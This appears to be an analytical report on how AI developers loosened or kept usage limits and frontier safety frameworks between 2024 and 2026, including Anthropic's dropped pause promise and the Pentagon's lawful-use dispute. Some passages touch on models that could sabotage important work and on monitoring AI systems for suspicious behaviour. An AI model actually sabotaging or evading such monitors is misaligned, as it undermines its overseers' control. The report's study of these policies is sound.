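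On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled specific cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He thanked The Guardian, whose sources outside Microsoft had information that the company could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. Journalists had detected the use, and Microsoft acted after confirming part of it.

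Enforcement came too late to stop the surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the data within days of the article, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut it off, and sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Israeli military officials told local newspapers that the unit had backed everything up and that its operations had not suffered. When another supplier is available, a limit set by one company can end only that company's part in a programme, as Microsoft's did.

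Microsoft's local staff may be part of the reason it missed the problem. The head of its Israeli subsidiary left in May 2026 after an investigation into whether the subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the military's use of Azure, according to a Globes report described in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use* reported that several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in the unit or were still reservists there.

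In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Microsoft promises closer checks before signing national security contracts and gives employees a way to report concerns anonymously. It still sells software, cloud services and AI translation to the ministry. Rights groups including EFF had asked Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. In December 2025, shareholders voted down a proposal to assess how well the company's human rights checks worked.

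Yotam Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, sees some value in companies acting as a check on state surveillance, because courts often defer to governments on national security. But he warns that security agencies may avoid foreign suppliers that can cut them off, and asks whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about the agency's use of Word and Excel. Israel's defence units have since moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder, so Microsoft seems to have lost some business by enforcing its ban.

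Microsoft never changed the rule and eventually enforced it, so "kept" is the nearest category. The label is generous, because a customer had apparently been breaking the rule for about three years.

### Anthropic closes a route through subsidiaries

Anthropic's terms already barred customers in unsupported regions such as China, but Chinese companies could get around this by using subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. On September 4, 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to any organisation whose ownership puts it under control from such a region, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A joint venture owned equally with a Chinese partner would not exceed the 50% threshold, but Anthropic could still exclude it if it judged that the Chinese partner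 had control.

The company gave two main reasons. Chinese law can force companies to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever their staff prefer. Chinese developers could use Claude for distillation, which means training their own models on a stronger model's answers.

TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the rule as the first of its kind announced by a major American AI firm. Turning away paying customers was a costly signal, but the rule also protected Anthropic's business, because distillation helps its competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had been calling for technological sanctions on China, particularly after China's DeepSeek released a surprisingly advanced model.

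Anthropic made this limit stricter and admitted that Chinese-owned companies had been using Claude despite the old version.

### Capability, competition and a new president

| Date | Change | US president | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI deletes its ban on military use | Biden | Withdrawn |
| June 2024 | Anthropic allows selected agencies to analyse foreign intelligence | Biden | Excepted |
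| November 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US defence agencies | Biden | Excepted |
| December 2024 | OpenAI agrees to work on drone defence, with its weapons ban still in place | Biden | Reinterpreted |
| February 2025 | Google removes its exclusions | Trump | Withdrawn |
| September 2025 | Microsoft cuts off services to Unit 8200 | Trump | Kept, after late enforcement |
| September 2025 | Anthropic bars Chinese-owned subsidiaries | Trump | Kept and extended |

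Donald Trump's return to office can explain at most one of the five loosenings, because the other four came before it. Meta made its announcement the day before the election. The government was also already promoting AI under Joe Biden, whose national security memorandum of October 2024 encouraged agencies to adopt it to stay ahead of foreign adversaries, according to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*.

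The timing suggests political influence more strongly in the case of Google, which changed its policy two weeks after Pichai attended Trump's inauguration. Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but that order never required Google to refuse weapons work. The new administration may have made Google less worried about political backlash, though nothing Google published confirms this.

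Competition is a better explanation for Google's change. By February 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all supplying the American military or helping its contractors, so Google's exclusions no longer did much to keep advanced AI out of defence. Competition explains OpenAI's deletion of its ban less well, because OpenAI acted before the other three.

OpenAI did have a growing market to consider. Annual military spending on AI-related federal contracts rose thirteenfold, from $355 million in the year to August 2022 to $4.6 billion a year later, according to a Brookings Institution analysis cited by GZERO Media. This increase came shortly before OpenAI dropped its ban, so B in the rule given earlier was rising fast.

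Better models probably created much of this demand, since the text generators of 2019 were of little use to an army. But the Pentagon was interested before the models were ready for serious work. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said that most current tools were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the department's ethical principles for AI. OpenAI deleted its ban two months later. It may have acted on what it expected its models to become able to do, in which case capability was a cause even though the models of the day were unreliable.

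Growing capability does not explain why some limits loosened while others tightened. In September 2025, Meta extended its waiver to more countries, Microsoft enforced its surveillance ban and Anthropic shut out Chinese-owned firms. Anthropic also added prohibitions on hacking to its usage policy that year, citing rapid progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. More capable models made permitted work more valuable but also made prohibited work more dangerous, so progress could lead a company to either loosen or tighten its limits.

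Most of these decisions are consistent with companies favoring the United States and its allies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google changed their rules to allow more use by those countries, while Anthropic tightened its rule against China. The argument that democracies should lead in AI supports both moves, and a company could sincerely believe it and also profit from it. Microsoft's decision is an exception, because Israel is a close American ally and the company objected to what Israel's military was doing. Employee protests and investor pressure help explain that decision, but both had begun before the May review cleared the ministry. Journalists then published specific new evidence in August, which Microsoft could check against its own records.

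## 2025–2026: Developers rewrite their conditions for deployment

In 2025 the best models began to approach the thresholds in their developers' frontier safety frameworks, and developers were due to introduce the safeguards they had promised for later. Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind all rewrote their conditions for deployment.

### OpenAI adds a clause about rivals

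In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its beta framework with one that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

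This clause is narrower than the one Anthropic had adopted in 2024, which applied as soon as a rival was about to pass a threshold. Only an actual release, which outsiders can see, can trigger OpenAI's clause. But OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, and it can easily stay more protective than a rival with hardly any safeguards.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, one of the four risks in its 2023 framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that in that framework, OpenAI set up a workstream for finding new kinds of risk and acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". None of the twelve frameworks they scored had a real process for finding new risks. Under the new framework, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision on each release, "including accepting residual risks", though the board can reverse it.

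### Anthropic narrows its security standard

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required the company to protect a model's weights against most thieves. The standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Eight days later, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

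The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains why. The company's main worry about biological and chemical weapons was that large numbers of people would get access to an unguarded model, and it thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so they added little to the risk.

The argument is reasonable as an estimate of likelihood, but a single thief could publish the weights, and then anyone could use the model without safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's reasons depended on anything that happened that spring, so it could have made the same argument in 2024. The deadline probably prompted the change. Perhaps Anthropic discovered while implementing the standard that part of it was pointless, or could not meet that part in time.

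In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before it had a model at the level below. It reasoned that dangerous abilities don't emerge in distinct groups.

The deployment safeguards were more successful. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, separate models that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. The company met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost, and some other companies adopted similar classifiers.

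### xAI and Google DeepMind replace specifics with discretion

Stelling and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, produced the most detailed comparison of the frameworks from this period. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. They scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving less credit for "may" than for "will". Two people assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all.

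| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A company that copied the best-scoring practice on every criterion would get 54%, so the immaturity of the science doesn't fully explain the low scores. But the scores measure what companies wrote rather than how well they carried it out. AI Lab Watch, which also counts other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while this study puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

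Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could compare versions.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testers | Commits to having them test safeguards | May give vetted testers or government agencies unredacted publications |
| xAI: law enforcement | Will notify immediately | May notify |
| Google DeepMind: AI research threshold | Substantially faster progress, such as twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
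| Google DeepMind: cyberattack thresholds | Two, with numerical benchmarks | One, with a shared definition |
| Google DeepMind: safety arguments | Will update them | May update them if monitoring shows a need |
| Google DeepMind: rivals | No provision | May consider how little its model adds to the risk from competitors |
| Google DeepMind: oversight | Names three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

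xAI's draft framework, published in February 2025, had included specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests, and did so without a model card, despite its commitment to share test results. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds. A draft is a weaker promise than a finished policy, but this sequence is hard to explain as a lesson about measurement, because xAI didn't replace the old thresholds with better ones.

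Google DeepMind's revision is more ambiguous. Its framework was the only one of the twelve to cover all four of the study's main risk areas, including harmful manipulation. But the revision made it harder to tell when a model had crossed a threshold, and it loosened the conditions for releasing a model that had. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may simplify its public document while strengthening its internal practice. They found no clear justification for either company's changes, so outsiders can't tell whether either company did this.

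Companies measured risk against their rivals' models in different ways. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and Google DeepMind compared some of its models' abilities with those of widely available models.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed that language from Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund compare the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, and conclude that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough.

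The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The table is based on version 3.4, which keeps this structure.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
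| A model can replace the rare experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and propose ways to detect the likeliest threats | Make the same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
| A model has enough access and skill that it could plausibly sabotage important work | Report on its abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that sabotage won't lead to a catastrophe |
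| AI dramatically speeds up AI research | Pursue listed goals in security, monitoring and testing | Make a strong argument that even states and company insiders can't misuse or steal the models |

Anthropic expects to meet the recommendations in the first and third rows, but doesn't guarantee it. Its own plan is much weaker than its recommendations in the other two. At the research threshold, for instance, it recommends that the industry protect weights at roughly Security Level 4, a standard from the think tank RAND that should stop most state-backed thieves. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy presented this standard as Anthropic's own commitment.

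Anthropic's new policy removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks. It also no longer mentions cyberattacks, which the old policy had listed for investigation without setting a threshold. Anthropic didn't explain either removal, according to Williams and Freund, but it kept all its existing safeguards.

Anthropic also retained a conditional form of its promise to delay. The promise covers "highly capable" models, those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their protections or delay until it can. When a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic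 will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

These conditions leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival lacked equivalent ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if it is clearly ahead or if its rivals are careful too. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases, but it doesn't promise one.

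In exchange, Anthropic added two kinds of public document. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explains why Anthropic went ahead with them. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets dated goals, such as keeping central records of all important AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic describes these as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

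### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that safety is a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If a careful developer pauses to build safeguards while its rivals carry on, the least careful companies set the pace. The careful developer also loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models and to influence the industry.

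The argument holds only if a careful company's pause adds more risk from careless rivals than it removes. Suppose the careful company's models carry a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless rival's carry 3%, about 4% in total. A pause would remove the 1%, so it would have to raise the rival's risk above 4% to make the world less safe. That could happen if the best researchers moved to the rival, or if the careful company stopped producing safety methods that the rival would have copied. A short pause would probably raise the rival's risk less than one that lasted for years.

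A pause might also reduce the rival's risk. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have shown credibly that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted governments to act. But they think the collective action problem is real and doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

Anthropic's second argument is that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. The tests were inconclusive enough to let the company avoid such a declaration. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

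According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, kept it and invoked the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option, because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to understate how much risk its own model added. But an outside body could also have decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, which would have removed that temptation while preserving the promise to pause. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should eventually judge developers' safety arguments.

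Under Anthropic's old policy, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing harmful goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold two weeks later. Anthropic was already doing some of the same work in its published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

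Growing capability contributed to Anthropic's rewrite, because higher thresholds required safeguards that the company doubted it could build alone. The company cites a RAND finding that an even higher level of security, meant to stop the most capable states, is "currently not possible". But it also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, which growing capability does not explain.

An escape clause in Anthropic's old policy allowed it to loosen its promise to pause if a rival lapsed, but Anthropic withdrew the promise before that condition was met. In its new policy, the company warns of a world in which one developer pauses while others press on, but acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic kept its promise to maintain ASL-3 protections.

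### How firm the old promise was

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always said it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. But Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that the company was responsible for that impression.

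In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter argued that people had chosen careers because of the promise to pause. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but had seen few specifics about who had promised what. A defender of the old policy replied that its text had been clear about when Anthropic would pause. The first critic answered that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

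That critic's standard would rule out every promise in a document that a company controls, including Microsoft's ban on selling face recognition to American police, which has lasted six years. Breaking a promise can still embarrass a company that was free to change it. But employees who described the policy as binding claimed more than the text supported, and some people had noticed this before version 3.0. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* called Anthropic's presentation misleading because the policy did not strictly require a pause and the commenter did not expect one.

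The change has made it harder for Anthropic to win trust for its new promises. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now consider all such commitments by AI developers worthless.

Anthropic also grades its own progress on the Roadmap. In April 2026 it reported completing its goal of launching ambitious security research projects, which required it only to start them. A more demanding goal was to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. It compared its automated system with bounties that had run from April to September. The comparison gives outsiders something specific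 to ask about, but Anthropic chose the goal and ran the test.

### The July 2026 index

Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near dangerous thresholds. Its panel called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

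Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents and a survey, which five companies completed and Alibaba and the three failing companies did not.

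The institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns, so the grades are best read as the judgment of a worried panel. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers add their own controls. The finding on pause commitments depends less on the reviewers' views, because anyone can compare the old and new documents. Williams and Freund, who are more sympathetic to Anthropic's change, agree that the company dropped the commitment.

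OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already taken competitors' behaviour into account in 2025, months before Anthropic's version 3.0, so the finding doesn't show that they copied it. They may have followed Anthropic's broader escape clause of 2024, or all three may have responded to the same competition.

### Anthropic crosses its new research threshold

Anthropic revised version 3.0 four times by July 2026, and many of the changes concerned the threshold for AI research. The February text referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean either that AI doubled the pace of progress or that it doubled researchers' productivity. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that it meant the pace of progress.

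Anthropic's example shows how demanding this is. In the example, a developer in a normal year triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its training methods, for a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), which a developer progressing at double the normal rate would achieve in one year.

Under Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, the threshold is met only if progress actually accelerates. If progress would have slowed to half its normal rate without AI, and AI doubles it back to normal, the threshold is not met, even though AI is responsible for half of the progress. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace might just continue.

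Version 3.2 let Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted a report, but it also reduced staff access to completely unredacted copies. Everyone with regular clearance had been entitled to one, and the new version required access for at least 200 people.

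The August Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the Risk Report. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

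In its broader investigation, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Because that interval includes 2, the data did not show whether the pace had doubled. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

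On November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner notes that the policy allows this, and that waiting for proof could mean acting too late, because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them. But Anthropic didn't identify the future models or publish its forecasts, and METR could not disclose some of that material.

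The declaration fits Anthropic's argument about incentives, since the company was willing to announce that it had crossed a threshold once doing so no longer risked a pause. METR's review may also have made it awkward for Anthropic to stay silent. Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to its own plan for security, monitoring and testing, but not to the stronger protections it recommends for the industry. When Zinner checked on November 12, Anthropic's policy page listed nothing newer than the August Risk Report, so version 3.4 appeared to be the latest.

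### Anthropic slows down alone

In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve safeguards and security. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

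Anthropic also promised that, after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei recommended that governments require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if self-improving AI needed six more generations to become extremely dangerous, 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total.

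These steps count against a strong version of the collective action argument, because Anthropic judged that it could slow down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which a company can accept a delay of weeks but not years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", chiefly because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks AI can be built safely.

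Outsiders can't easily confirm the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. But Anthropic told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them would have carried legal risk, so it probably did postpone something.

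### Telling learning from erosion

A developer may revise its framework because it has learned that a rule was badly designed, or because it wants to escape the rule. Stelling and colleagues recommend change logs that give reasons, so that outsiders can tell the difference. Outsiders can also consider when the revision was made and whether it loosened or tightened the rule.

| Revision | Change log and reason | Timing | Direction |
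|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Both | Eight days before its first ASL-3 release | Looser |
| xAI, August 2025 | No clear justification | The month after Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds | Looser |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No clear justification | No clear link to a release | Mostly looser |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Both, at length | Two weeks after it struggled to rule out a threshold | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting |
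| Anthropic, April 2026 (version 3.2) | A log entry without a detailed reason | No clear link to a release | Stricter on outside review |

Readers can't always rely on developers' change logs to record important changes accurately. Anthropic's log for 2024 left out the company's broader escape clause, and OpenAI's usage policy log described the deletion of its military ban as a clarification.

In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that frequent deadlines led to rushed work. That may be true, but a three-day delay does not by itself justify an extra three months. The argument would be more convincing if it also explained why the interval needed to double.

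A company may examine a rule properly only when it has to follow it, so suspicious timing doesn't prove that a change to the rule was unjustified. An independent reviewer who saw the company's internal assessment could judge whether the rule was unworkable or merely inconvenient. Without one, it is reasonable to be most suspicious when loosening a rule lets a company release a model it would otherwise have had to withhold.

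The direction of changes is most informative over many revisions. If developers were revising their rules only because of what they had learned, they should often find that an old rule was too lax, especially as their models became more dangerous. Yet three-quarters of the material changes that Zhu counted weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Some of the relocated commitments may have survived elsewhere, so the figure may overstate how much was lost, but learning alone is unlikely to explain such a one-sided pattern.

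## 2026: Anthropic keeps two limits against the Pentagon, and others accept lawful-use terms

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic's new policy took effect without the old promise to pause, one of the company's best-known commitments. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, met Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to let the military use Claude for anything the law allows. Anthropic refused, risking billions of dollars to keep two other promises, and the government moved to cut it out of federal work.

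### The January memo and the February deadline

On January 9, Hegseth set out the Department of War's new AI strategy in a memo (Department of War, 2026). He wanted no supplier's usage policy to restrict lawful military work, and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. He also wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. In his view, the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model might do something its users did not intend.

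By then the department had been negotiating with Anthropic for months. Judge Rita Lin later set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. That fall it discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give its three million staff access to AI, and told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction.

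In 2024 Anthropic allowed its models to be used for foreign intelligence analysis. By January 2026 its policy for the Pentagon's suppliers already permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection as well. In the negotiations it agreed to give up most of the remaining restrictions, but it would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft wording from December to March. At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that other suppliers had never raised them, and that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, if it did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m.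 on February 27. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out in his refusal that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Department of War and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth barred any company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft maker with military contracts from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

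On March 3 Hegseth made formal determinations against Anthropic under two laws, and the company received notice the next day. The designation was narrower than the one his post had described. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it covered their use of Claude only as a direct part of their contracts with the department. The two sides were still negotiating on March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal. Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, one for each law.

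### The reasons behind the two limits

Better models should weaken Anthropic's weapons limit, which rests mainly on unreliability, and make its surveillance limit, which rests mainly on rights, more important.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 targeting decisions. With a 1% error rate it picks 100 wrong targets, and with a 0.01% error rate it picks one. Now suppose a model with the same error rates compiles profiles of 10,000 people from records of their movements and web browsing. The improvement raises the number of accurate profiles from 9,900 to 9,999, so the better model intrudes on slightly more people's privacy, and its owner has more reason to use it.

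The two reasons overlap somewhat. In the emails that Lin quotes, Amodei justified both limits partly by how Claude behaves, arguing that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. A better model could fix that, but would not resolve his other objection, that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

The department did not accept Amodei's offer to help make the systems more reliable. Anthropic's reason for the weapons limit could no longer apply if models become reliable enough, but the company has not said what would end the limit. It has not named an error rate, a test or an outside judge to determine when a model is ready for weapons.

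Both limits count as kept because Anthropic has not agreed to remove either one, whether or not the department obeyed them. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, so it relied on the department's word.

### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on February 27, the day Trump banned Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The list is longer than Anthropic's, but the contract wording OpenAI published is weaker than the list.

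The contract starts by letting the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and established safety protocols. Anthropic had refused to give this permission without two exceptions. The department decides what its operations require, so the "operational requirements" condition restrains it very little.

The weapons clause forbids the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control of a particular weapon, the clause does not forbid the system from directing it. OpenAI's red line has no such condition. The limit on high-stakes decisions also covers only those that already need a person's approval under the same rules.

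The next clause cites Directive 3000.09, the department's January 25, 2023, policy on autonomous weapons. It requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before the department uses AI in such systems. Such testing would help with Amodei's worry about reliability, but a weapon could pass every test and still operate without a person in control.

The contract requires the department's intelligence work to follow the Fourth Amendment, two surveillance and security statutes, a presidential order and the department's own directives. It bars using the system for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. A surveillance programme with some internal rules is arguably constrained, and the department could argue that data anyone can buy is not private. The contract also bars use for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow it. That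 act already restricts the military's role in policing, so the clause mostly repeats existing law.

On March 2 OpenAI announced two much stronger additions. The first prohibits the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second clarifies that this ban covers deliberate tracking, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Amodei had used this kind of data as his example of lawful surveillance that AI makes dangerous.

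The first addition begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which might limit the ban to what the law already forbids, but the second makes that reading difficult because the government can lawfully buy such data. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a larger gap, since they would probably allow the department to keep information about Americans that it picked up while monitoring foreigners.

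OpenAI also said it had been assured that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services without a new agreement. The assurance excludes some of the agencies best equipped for surveillance until OpenAI signs such an agreement.

### Would the contract survive a change of policy?

OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to keep to current standards even if it or Congress later relaxed them. If so, OpenAI has solved one of the main problems with lawful-use terms, which is that the customer can help decide what is lawful.

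The published clauses only partly support this claim. They tie only one rule, Directive 3000.09, to a dated version. The years 1947 and 1978 are part of the two statutes' names, and Congress has amended both laws since. Lawyers usually read phrases such as "applicable law" to mean the law in force at the time, and the weapons clause refers simply to "Department policy". OpenAI may be relying on wording that it has not published.

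The department was already changing its policies. In his January memo, Hegseth told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. If the board waived a rule requiring human control of a weapon, the contract's limit on that weapon could disappear without an amendment.

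OpenAI's other safeguards depend less on what the law says. It runs its models only on cloud servers, not on "edge" devices such as drones. It controls the safety classifiers that screen the department's use of its models, and can update them. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved.

| Part of the contract | If the department relaxes its policies | If a capable model can run on a drone |
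|---|---|---|
| Human control of weapons | Weakens with the policy, unless today's rules are frozen in | Applies only where a rule requires human control |
| Testing under the 2023 directive | Probably still binds | Still requires testing |
| March ban on domestic surveillance | Probably still binds | Still binds |
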